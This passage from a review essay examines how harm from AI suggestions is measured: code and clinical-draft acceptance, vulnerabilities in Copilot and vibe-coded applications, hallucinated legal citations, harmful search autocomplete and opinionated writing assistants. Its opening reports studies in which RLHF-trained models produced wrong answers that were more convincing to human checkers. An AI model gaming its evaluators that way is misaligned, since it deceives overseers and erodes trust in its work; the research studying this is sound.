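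In a pilot study for their programming experiment, people mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. Ten students then had up to ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before this training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards, while the share of programs that were correct barely changed. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

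On questions about long stories, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the models misled people much less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software in the story experiments had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The system that assigned the rewards was never given the stories. The model could therefore earn a high reward only by sounding right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two story rewards with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. They did not repeat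 the tests with people.

The programming result holds up better, although the software also cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. On the same page, the original researchers reply that cutting inputs is common in practice and that real reviewers don't have time to read long documents either. The programming experiment is also closer to code completion than the other experiment, but it had only ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

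Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and add that this has happened in real products trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators. Cursor's Tab model learns from users, so their critique gives little reassurance about it. But there is no direct evidence that Tab's flawed suggestions have become more convincing. To find out, Cursor could give programmers flawed suggestions from versions of the model before and after the training, without saying which version each came from, and compare the pass-through rates.

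### Acceptance, retention and finished tasks

Acceptance might still be useful if it showed which tools help people do their work. *The RealHumanEval* tested this with 243 participants, mostly students, who had 35 minutes to solve as many short Python tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, some had completions from one of three models, and the rest could chat with one of four models.

People accepted 5% of completions from CodeLlama-34b, 9% from the smaller CodeLlama-7b and 15% from GPT-3.5, so CodeLlama-34b ranked last by acceptance rate. But with completions and chat combined, people using CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less per task than people without AI, while those using CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds more.

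Several of these differences could be due to chance, including the gap between 5% and 9% (p = 0.19). In the clearest case, people using chat finished tasks about 23% faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, although they copied code from a slightly smaller share of its answers (27% against 29%). Participants also rated chat much more helpful than completions, though they performed about equally well with either. Some complained that CodeLlama-34b answered slowly or completed code in the wrong programming language. Such annoyances can lower acceptance without slowing people down much overall.

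Retention matched performance better. The researchers checked whether each accepted completion was still in the code, word for word, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Completions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b stayed in the code more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, and those two models also helped more. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result supports GitHub's decision to measure what people keep.

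The study didn't measure security, and retention could be a misleading measure of it. People delete code that visibly fails, but they keep code like the shop's injectable query because it works. Suppose that of 100 accepted suggestions, 10 crash and 7 others have a hidden security flaw. After the programmer deletes the 10 that crash, the share with a hidden flaw rises from 7% to 7.8%. An exact text match also counts a suggestion as deleted if she renames one variable, even though any flaw in it remains.

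### Drafts in clinical records

Hospital record systems log whether a clinician starts a reply from the AI draft or a blank page. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed such logs for 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of drafts. Usage rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the model's instructions. Doctors preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

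*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure from a Dutch hospital. Over 16 weeks, 100 clinicians in 14 specialties sent 919 replies and started 58% of them from the draft. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, while the Dutch study counted only replies that clinicians sent.

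The Dutch figure also depends on what counts as use. The headline 58% counts all 529 replies that began with the draft. By the study's main test, only 227 of them, or 25% of all replies, kept more than 10% of the draft's wording. But that test relies on BLEU-1, an imperfect score for how many words two texts share. The replies that kept less than 10% by that score had a median overlap of 58% with the draft by a related score, ROUGE-1.

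Scores like these measure editing distance, or how much a person changed the text. If they show that clinicians in one specialty rewrite most drafts, that is a good reason to improve the drafts for that specialty, but they can't show whether the changes made a reply safer. Suppose a draft tells the patient "You can take ibuprofen with your blood-pressure tablets", and the doctor changes "can" to "cannot". The advice is now the opposite, but seven of the eight words (88%) still match, which is close to the median overlap of 86% in the Dutch replies that kept a large part of the draft. A reply with low overlap can also be unsafe, since a doctor can edit a draft and leave the error in, as many did in the experiment by Biro and colleagues.

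Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues didn't count errors in either the drafts or the replies, so their data can't support their suggestion that the results imply safe use.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) shows real edits of a kind a score would not capture. One draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept the friendly opening about the patient's knee but advised an examination before any X-ray. In another case, the doctor kept the pleasantries about a holiday and a trip to Thailand but replaced an offer to prescribe a new dose with a question about its side effects.

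Their logs also showed that access to drafts led doctors to spend about 22% more time reading before they began a reply, with no significant change in writing time. The extra time suggests that they read the drafts. However, the logs measure only the time between clicks, so a doctor checking a dose against the patient's record looks the same as one interrupted by a phone call.

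## What reaches finished work: code repositories, vulnerability records and court filings

Usage logs stop soon after a person accepts a suggestion. Other researchers start from finished work: published code, vulnerabilities in released software, and court filings. Any flaw they find has already got past whoever was supposed to check it. They then have to work out whether an AI tool wrote the flawed part, which can be harder than finding the flaw.

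### Copilot's code in public projects

An accepted suggestion looks like any other code, so Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, relied on what programmers had written about their own files. They searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot" in Python and JavaScript files and in project descriptions, and found 3,589 results after removing duplicates. Two of the researchers checked these by hand and discarded files that only mentioned Copilot or solved practice exercises. They kept 733 files, 672 with code from Copilot and 61 with code from two similar tools, CodeWhisperer and Codeium.

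The researchers ran CodeQL and a second scanner on every file, then checked the warnings by hand. The AI-written code had at least one weakness in 200 of the 733 files (27.3%). Those 200 files had 628 weaknesses, including 27 cases of SQL injection.

This figure is about a third lower than the 40% in Pearce and colleagues' early Copilot test, but the studies differed in too many ways to show how much of the gap came from programmers filtering out flaws. Pearce and colleagues chose tasks that invited a particular weakness, looked only for that weakness, and counted suggestions without anyone choosing which to keep. The programmers in Fu and colleagues' sample chose their own tasks, including games and small scripts, and the scanners checked for every weakness they had a rule for.

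Longer files, like longer suggestions, are more likely to contain a flaw even if their code is no worse line for line. Half of the GitHub files had more than 74 lines, while the median program in the replication of the Copilot test had 42.

Some of the 628 weaknesses may be harmless. The most common type, with 114 cases, was predictable random numbers. That is serious when the number protects a password reset, but not when it decides where a monster appears in a game. The total also includes 14 calls with the wrong number of arguments and seven pieces of code that never run, which are usually ordinary bugs. But the scanners will also have missed some flaws.

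The sample is also unusual because programmers rarely credit a tool in writing. One file has the comment "Github Copilot wrote this class with just the class name as prompt!" A programmer who writes that is showing off the tool, and may have edited its output less than one who uses it all day without mentioning it. Most of the projects were small and little known, and most of the code dates from 2022 and 2023. The 27.3% is therefore a failure rate per file in finished work, measured on an unusual group of files.

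Fu and colleagues also tested whether Copilot's chat feature could repair 295 of the weaknesses. Its built-in repair command removed 19.3% of them. When the researchers pasted in the scanners' warnings, the share rose to 55.5%. With those warnings, Copilot repaired all 12 hard-coded passwords but none of the 15 cases where a user's input could run commands on the computer. A team that scans and repairs accepted code can remove many flaws, but some of the most dangerous ones may remain.

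### Applications that agents wrote almost alone

In vibe coding, a person describes an application in ordinary language and an AI agent builds it. The person accepts the code without close inspection, according to *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper on checking such code before release. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) studied applications built this way, which are about as close as field evidence comes to AI output with no human filter.

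The researchers found 74,800 projects by looking for traces that two agents, Claude Code and Lovable, leave behind, such as a settings folder with a particular name. They kept an application only if an AI tool had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of the commits and 90% of the lines carried an AI label. After they removed tutorials and projects that were too small or too large, 9,041 applications remained. Of these, 984 were web applications that anyone could reach online, and the researchers drew 200 of them at random.

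Four AI audits of each application produced 11,150 reports of possible vulnerabilities. Merging duplicates left 2,125. An AI agent then checked whether an attacker's input could reach each flaw and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which cut the number to 1,287. Two researchers reviewed the remaining cases and confirmed the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. This process gives much stronger evidence than a scanner warning. The audits also seem to have missed little, since two outside experts examined 20 applications without seeing the reports and found nothing new.

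Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. In one application, the sign-in page looks up the visitor's email address and logs them in without checking the password. The agent left a comment saying that someone should add the check later, but nobody did. Anyone who knows a customer's email address can sign in as that customer, but an owner who tests the page with her own email and password will see it work.

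Larger applications had more vulnerabilities but fewer per line.

| Lines of code | Applications | Vulnerabilities per application | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

Users of the largest applications face nearly six times as many vulnerabilities as users of the smallest, even though the largest applications are the safest by the measure in the last column.

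Deng and colleagues infer from the speed of the work that review of the code was unlikely, though they did not measure it. The median application had about 8,250 lines, and its first and last commits were about eight days apart. The inference is reasonable, and another of their results supports it. They had an agent repeat 70 of the tasks that had led to a vulnerability, using different models and instructions. The vulnerability came back in 434 of 1,680 runs, and in 90 of those the agent had explicitly identified the risk. It often left a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem, so an owner who read what the agent wrote could have caught some of these flaws.

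How often the vulnerability returned also depended on the person's instructions. It returned in 25.7% of runs with a short, non-expert request. Asking for code that was "ready for production" reduced this to 11.0%, while a detailed technical request raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the details too literally. Each of these tasks had already gone wrong once, so the percentages don't apply to an average task.

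### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Most flaws in small applications never get a public record, but flaws in widely used software more often get a CVE identifier. Researchers at Georgia Tech count the flaws with CVEs that AI tools introduced. They found at least 35 disclosed in March 2026, up from 6 in January and 15 in February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The project's site, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, gave a total of 78 from May 1, 2025 to March 24, 2026, including 43 of high or critical severity.

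The project's software starts with the commit that fixed a vulnerability and finds the earlier commit that introduced the affected lines. It then checks that earlier commit for the signature of any of 40 AI tools, such as a note naming Claude Code as co-author. If it finds one, a language model reads the code and judges whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

When an agent writes the shop's injectable query and signs the commit, the project can count the flaw if someone later reports and fixes it. But if a programmer accepts the same line with Tab and commits it under her own name, there is no signature and the project can't detect the tool's role. The ten most recent entries on the March 24 page all involved coding agents, eight of them Claude Code and two Devin. The count therefore provides very little information about grey-text suggestions.

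It misses many vulnerabilities from agents as well. The software had scanned 46,831 security advisories but could trace a fix for only 24% of them. Some projects also remove the signatures. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, gives the example of OpenClaw, which appears to be largely AI-written. It has more than 300 advisories, but only about 20 show clear signs of AI. From projects like that, Zhao estimates that the true number is 5 to 10 times the researchers' count. The estimate is rough, because other projects may not remove signatures as often.

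The 200 applications that Deng and colleagues audited had about 15 times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as the Georgia Tech project had traced in nearly eleven months. The comparison is a little unfair, since few people would request a CVE for a hobbyist's website, but it shows how little of the problem a public record can cover.

Georgia Tech SSLab calls its numbers "a strict lower bound". They are probably too low, but "strict" is too strong. A signature shows that a tool contributed to a commit, but a person may have written the flawed line. The Vibe Security Radar method page also says the software can pick the wrong commit and the language model can misjudge borderline cases.

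### Invented citations in court

Legal drafting has a similar problem. A language model may support an argument with a court decision that doesn't exist, and the person who files the document is supposed to notice. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

Specialised legal research tools hallucinate even though they look up real documents before they answer. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues measured hallucinations in 17% to 33% of such tools' outputs. The tools tested are now fairly old, and the figures shouldn't be read as rates of invented cases, because a tool can also hallucinate by citing a real case for a point the case doesn't support.

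Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the main record of what gets past people, a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the company Vaquill (2026). It includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. It also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that the party had used AI.

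Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Like the owner of a vibe-coded application, someone without legal training may not know how to check what the tool produced. The total is therefore weaker evidence about lawyers' ability to filter AI drafts than its size suggests.

Trained people also miss errors. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who headed his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had its own rules on AI, and over 200 staff had completed its training programme. After he learned that his brief contained fabricated quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but still described the decisions inaccurately. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. The cases he cited were real, so someone had to read them to find the error, because checking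 that they existed would not have exposed it. His correction resembles the doctors' edits that changed a faulty draft but left the error in.

Sometimes it isn't clear that the person chose to use an AI tool. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in England. According to the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A lawyer in that position may think she is reading a search result and check it less carefully than she would a draft she had asked for.

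### A count without a denominator

The studies of Copilot files and vibe-coded applications began with a set of work and counted how much of it was flawed, so they can give a percentage. The vulnerability count and the court database contain only failures. Nobody knows how many AI-written commits or AI-assisted filings were sound, which means that neither record gives a failure rate. The number of entries depends on four things:

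recorded failures = AI-assisted pieces of work × share that are flawed × share of flawed pieces that someone detects × share of those that the record attributes to AI

We know only the number of cases in the database, which is 2,184. Suppose the database included every case that courts noticed. If people had filed one million AI-assisted documents and courts had noticed a tenth of those with hallucinations, about 2.2% of the documents would have been flawed. If people had filed 20 million and courts had noticed half of the flawed ones, the share would be about 0.02%. The filing totals and detection rates are invented, and we can't tell from the database which scenario is closer to the truth.

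The 78 vulnerabilities make up about 0.2% of all advisories, or 0.7% of those with a fix, but neither figure is the share of AI-written code that is vulnerable. The advisories with no AI signature can't be treated as human-written, either. Zhao told The Register that his team simply could not detect AI involvement in those cases.

Growth in a count is also hard to interpret. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that Charlotin's database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, or about three a day. It then grew by about five a day until October 2026. People may have become more careless, or AI use may have spread. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have started checking citations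 more often. If use and detection both doubled, the count would quadruple even if the share of flawed documents stayed the same.

eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection is the main reason, because in that case people should also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. The argument is weaker than it looks. Few people have any reason to recheck the citations in a lawsuit that ended two years ago, so better detection mostly adds new cases.

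Comparing tools by their number of entries has the same problem. Claude Code accounts for most of the recent entries on the Georgia Tech page, but it may also write more code than other tools or sign its commits more consistently. Five of the ten most recent entries were from OpenClaw, so one project's habits can also noticeably change the monthly total.

Counts also depend on what is included as a case. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom by late October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that, a month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. The Bureau included other problems with AI, such as a police officer asking Copilot to write a tear-jerking statement for a victim's mother. The two counts don't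 contradict each other, because they cover different places, periods and kinds of mistake.

### Flaws that disappear before anyone counts them

Finished work is also subject to survivorship bias, because it leaves out whatever people discarded. If a programmer notices a query vulnerable to injection and deletes it before publishing, it never enters a public project. Finished work is therefore a better guide than raw suggestions to the harm that users face, but researchers can't calculate a pass-through rate from it because they don't know how many flawed suggestions people rejected.

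The Georgia Tech count leaves out other flaws because nobody has found them. It includes a vulnerability only after someone discovers it, reports it and publishes a fix. Suppose two projects each contain ten AI-written vulnerabilities. One has active maintainers who find and fix eight, and the other has an owner who stopped looking at the code once it went online. The count may include eight from the first project and none from the second, although the second is now more dangerous.

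In court, an invented case is more likely to be discovered when the other side has a lawyer who looks it up. If both parties settle before a judge rules, there may be no decision to put in a database. False statements about real cases are probably underrepresented too, since checking them requires reading the decision, which takes longer than finding that a case doesn't exist.

### Whether AI was responsible

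People can also blame AI for errors it may not have made. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer couldn't explain them but said nobody had used generative AI to write that part, and the court did not establish where they came from. A tracker of AI failures listed the case among 48 documented incidents, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). Neither the fake citations nor the lawyer's denial proves whether AI was used.

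Even when attribution is right, none of these records shows whether people would have done better alone. Fu and colleagues did not scan similar human-written files. Deng and colleagues found access-control flaws in 64% of the vibe-coded applications. They print this result beside a figure of 3.74% for applications in data from OWASP, a software security non-profit, but rightly warn against comparing the two directly. Four AI audits and two human reviewers per application would probably find more flaws than ordinary testing in anyone's code. A fair comparison would put human-written applications of similar size and purpose through the same audit.

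*VibeGuard* cites one attempt to compare AI-generated code with human code, in which the code-review company CodeRabbit found 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-generated code. That figure covers all kinds of issues, so the ratio for security flaws could be higher or lower. A comparison based on labels would have to treat unlabelled code as human, although some of it came from AI tools. Suppose AI-written code has 20 flaws per 100 files and human-written code has 10. If 30% of the unlabelled files are AI-written, the unlabelled group has 13 flaws per 100 files, and AI code appears about 1.5 times as flawed as human code instead of twice as flawed.

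Older work offers a cleaner human baseline. A court could draw 1,000 recent filings at random, check every citation and publish the share with an invented case, without knowing who had used AI. If it found none, the true share would probably be below 0.3%. It could then do the same with filings from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, to see how often people used to cite cases that don't exist. This is harder with code, because maintainers have had years to repair programs from before Copilot. Researchers would need to examine each program as it stood when first released.

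## Harms that do not depend on acceptance

A suggestion can cause harm just by being displayed, even if the user rejects it. Suppose a woman types her plumber's name into a search engine and the search box suggests adding "fraud". She ignores the suggestion, types "phone number" and makes her call. A log would show one rejected suggestion, which adds nothing to the pass-through rate or the per-accepted-output failure rate. But she has read the accusation, and the plumber may lose a customer over it.

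A suggestion might also change what someone thinks or writes even after they reject it. This is harder to establish because people who use a writing assistant usually also accept some of its text.

### Completions that accuse or demean

Search engines base their completions largely on other people's searches, including hateful ones. *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2013 UN Women campaign that used real completions, such as "be trusted" after "women cannot", to draw attention to sexism.

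Hazen and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, count a completion as problematic if it may be unexpectedly offensive, discriminatory or biased, or may promote deceit, misinformation or other harmful content. A list of banned words can't capture this definition, because the same words can be harmless or defamatory. "Serial killer" next to a person's name is defamation unless the person is one. "Prince William trash" is probably a search for refuse collection in Prince William County, Virginia, though it looks like an insult.

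Whether a suggestion is problematic can also depend on what the user has typed so far. In *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) asked crowd workers to judge search completions in experiments that varied the typed fragment, the purpose of the search and the list of completions. Some completions were problematic on their own and others only after a particular fragment. Hazen and colleagues give the example of "why do teens" completed with "commit suicide". A worried parent might reasonably ask the full question, but someone who typed only the first three words had not raised the subject. A grader who sees the finished query without knowing which part the user typed would probably pass it.

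Rejecting a suggestion also comes too late when the suggestion reveals private data. Hazen and colleagues include the home address of a named person among the things a completion could reveal, though they describe a type of completion and not a recorded incident. A stalker who sees the address can write it down without accepting the completion. The person who lives there may never find out, and would not appear as a user in the tool's usage logs.

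Google bans predictions in several general categories, such as hateful, harassing and sexually explicit content, and has extra rules for autocomplete. Predictions may not take a position for or against a politician or party, make claims about the integrity of an election, or repeat health claims that could be medically dangerous. Another rule, from 2016, covers disparaging or sensitive terms next to a person's name. When Google removes a reported prediction, it often looks for close variations too. The rules apply only to the predictions Google shows, and anyone can still type the whole search.

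These rules have not kept out all negative completions. *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (Liu, Pinoli and colleagues, 2024) found negative suggestions about every social group it examined. Google and Baidu also differed in how they suppressed or changed queries. An audit like this needs no data on what users accept, because it measures what the search engine displays.

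### The founder and the word "Betrug"

Google's completions joined the full name of a company's founder and chairman, "R.S.", to "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). The founder and the company, which sold food supplements and cosmetics through network marketing, brought claims against Google, according to IPRspr, a collection of German court decisions. In *Google “Autocomplete”* (May 2013), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that Google must delete completions that violate a person's rights in this way, and sent the case back to the lower court.

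Google could not rely on the protection that German law gives to companies that merely pass on other people's information. The court reasoned that autocomplete creates something new out of users' behaviour, which makes Google a creator of content (WILMap, *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*). However, under the ruling, a search engine has no general duty to check completions in advance, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It becomes liable once it knows of a violation, and must then prevent further ones.

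The plumber in the opening example would therefore have to discover the completion and report it before the search engine had to act. Under a rule like this, it makes sense to measure how many people see a completion after it is reported and before it is removed, and whether it later reappears. If 50 people a day search for his name and removal takes ten days, the accusation will appear in 500 more searches after the company learns of it.

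### Displays and people exposed

The simplest measure of this kind of harm is the share of displays that contain a flawed suggestion. A display can hold several suggestions, so this rate can be higher than the rate per suggestion. If 0.1% of suggestions are flawed and each display lists ten, up to 1% of displays contain a flawed suggestion.

A random sample of searches gives a poor estimate of the rate because many of the worst completions follow fragments that people rarely type. Hazen and colleagues explain that when few people search for something, a small group can push its own phrase into the list of suggestions by searching for it repeatedly. In Bing's logs, they also found misspellings, such as "eediot", that would get an insult past a filter.

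Suppose rare fragments make up 2% of displays and 5% of those displays are flawed, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is:

0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%

Half of the flawed displays then come from 2% of the searches. A random sample of 1,000 displays would include about 20 with rare fragments, and on average only one of those would be flawed. A better method is to sample the two groups separately, with perhaps 500 displays from each, and weight the results by each group's share of all displays. The sample of rare fragments would contain about 25 flawed displays, enough to see what kinds of flaws occur.

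Search companies also look for bad completions directly. Hazen and colleagues describe teams that probe the search engine for weaknesses, and templates, such as "is" followed by a person's name, that often attract insults. These methods are good for finding completions to remove, but they can't measure how often bad completions appear, because the testers look where they expect trouble.

Even a well-estimated average is a poor measure of harm to one person. The plumber's name makes up a negligible share of all searches, so the false accusation hardly changes the overall rate. The figure that matters to him is the share of searches for his name that show the accusation, which is 100%.

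The share of users exposed at least once is a more useful measure of harm to people who read completions. If 0.2% of displayed lists are flawed and someone sees 1,000 lists a year, the chance of seeing at least one flawed list that year is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The share of users exposed is lower if the flaws cluster in unusual searches that few people make.

People also do not read every suggestion on the screen. Eye-tracking research on search boxes has found that they look mainly at the top completions, even when the ranking is poor, much as programmers anchor on the first code suggestion. An insult ranked first therefore probably reaches more readers than one ranked eighth.

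A company could bring all these rates to zero by showing nothing. Hazen and colleagues describe a milder version, in which the search engine hides the whole list if several of the top candidates are problematic. In 2020, neither Google nor Bing offered any completions for "muslims are" or "catholics are". A fair evaluation would also count the useful completions lost this way.

### A writing assistant that takes sides

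A writing assistant may cause harm even when no single suggestion can be counted as flawed. For example, it might complete "In my view" with an argument that the death penalty violates the US Constitution. People seriously defend that position, so a grader would have no reason to call the sentence flawed. But if the assistant offers every user only arguments on that side, it may shift what many of them write and believe.

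In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that continued their text in grey whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good when it helped one group and bad when it helped the other.

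Five hundred other people then judged the opinion in each sentence. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good. With the favourable assistant, participants were 2.04 times as likely to argue this. The figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is probably an odds ratio, which would mean a rise from 28% to about 44%. The critical assistant had an effect of about the same size in the other direction.

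In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect on attitudes was about 0.2 standard deviations, less than half the effect on the text (0.5). The control group had no assistant, so comparing it with either treated group mixes the effect of the assistant's opinion with the effect of having an assistant. But the two assistants moved people in opposite directions, which having an assistant can't explain by itself.

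Few participants noticed the slant. Ten percent of those who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed with it said its suggestions were unbalanced.

### How much of the effect is copying

A biased assistant will produce biased text if people accept its sentences. Participants in the treated groups took 11.5% of their sentences entirely from the assistant and wrote another 25% jointly with it. A rough calculation suggests that these shares are large enough to matter.

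Jakesch and colleagues scored a sentence 1 if it argued that social media is good, −1 if it argued that social media is bad and 0 otherwise. The control group averaged about −0.10, and each assistant moved the average by about 0.29 towards its intended side. That side was supported by 86% of the assistant's full sentences and 62% of the sentences it completed. If the full sentences that participants copied and the sentences the assistant completed supported the intended side at those rates, and replaced average sentences from the control group, they alone would have moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25.

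Copying could therefore explain most of the change in the text. Its true contribution is probably smaller, since people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions and might have written something similar anyway. Jakesch and colleagues also found the slant from the first sentence onward. They see this as a sign that the assistant did not persuade people gradually with arguments, but copying would produce the same pattern.

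The survey is better evidence of influence, because nobody could accept a suggestion while answering it. But the change in attitude may have depended on suggestions accepted earlier. Jakesch and colleagues discuss a psychological theory that people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour, so someone who accepts a sentence praising social media may later conclude that she likes social media. About a quarter of the participants accepted nothing. Their attitudes would help show whether the change depended on acceptance, but the main results don't list them separately.

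*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments from a follow-up study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant that favoured testing, and some first read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments. People with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group on a five-point scale. The assistant had a stronger effect than the list.

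About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words. Dolan writes that the shift occurred "even among" them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports a shift in a group "including" them, and Williams-Ceci uses the same word in Dolan's interview. "Including" makes a much weaker claim, because the group's average would still have shifted by about half a point if everyone who accepted something had moved by 0.7 points and nobody else had moved. Williams-Ceci says only that exposure "may be enough".

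A separate result for people who accept no suggestions would also need careful interpretation, because researchers do not assign people to that group. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. Non-accepters are therefore likely to start further from its position than the control group, so comparing the two groups directly would tend to understate any influence on non-accepters. Researchers can address this by comparing each non-accepter's opinion with the one they held earlier. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while the control group did not.

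A person counts as having accepted nothing if she never used the accept key, but she may still have retyped a phrase from the grey text, as some of the students with the Java tool did with lines of code. The log records that as a rejection, even though the suggested words are in her essay.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examined whether suggestions influence the topics people write about, rather than their opinions. In 1,291 sessions with a one-sided assistant, a topic was more likely to appear in the final essay if the assistant had suggested it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. In interviews with 19 other writers, the researchers found that people often started reading suggestions before working out their own ideas, then developed what they had read. The writers still felt in full control because they could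 always edit the text.

The interviews make it plausible that rejected text influences what people write, but the topic result has another possible cause. The assistant continues what the person has written, so it may suggest a topic she was about to discuss anyway. For example, if she has just complained about her teenage daughter's phone, it may suggest a sentence on teenage mental health when she was already going to write about that. Accounting for accepted text doesn't rule out this explanation.

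A cleaner experiment would add a group who can see the suggestions at the cursor but cannot accept them. Comparing this group with people writing alone would show the effect of seeing the text, and comparing it with ordinary users would show the effect of being able to accept it. The fixed list in the first experiment partly did this, but people read it before they started writing, so it differed from the assistant in timing as well. Participants might still retype what they saw, which the researchers could check by comparing the essays with the suggestions.

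Code suggestions may also influence people who reject them. In the shopping-list trial, two students saw the "use after free" bug in suggestions and never accepted it, but their final programs contained it. They may have picked up the approach from the rejected suggestions or made the mistake on their own, and two people are far too few to tell which.

### Whether warnings help

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased, and others afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in attitudes.

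In a different kind of task, warning people that an AI system could be wrong made them less likely to repeat its errors when they later worked without it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments in which participants decided from the colours of cells in a tissue sample whether a patient had a disease, first with a biased AI system and then without it.

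One likely reason for the difference is that a person who doubts the AI's answer about a tissue sample can count the cells, while a writer warned about a slant has no correct opinion to check against. Each argument may also look reasonable by itself. Roughly three-quarters of the people who used the biased assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News.

As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to AI for help. A tool could build this in by holding back suggestions until the writer has made a few notes. This may help, since the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed were most open to a suggested idea when they didn't yet have their own, but it needs a trial.

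It is also unclear how long the shifts last. Jakesch and colleagues thought theirs was probably transient, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. Both teams deliberately gave their assistants a strong slant, and most commercial tools are probably less one-sided. But people use those tools every day, while the experiments lasted a single session. Naaman points out that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could decide an election, but neither team measured votes.

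### Writers who become more alike

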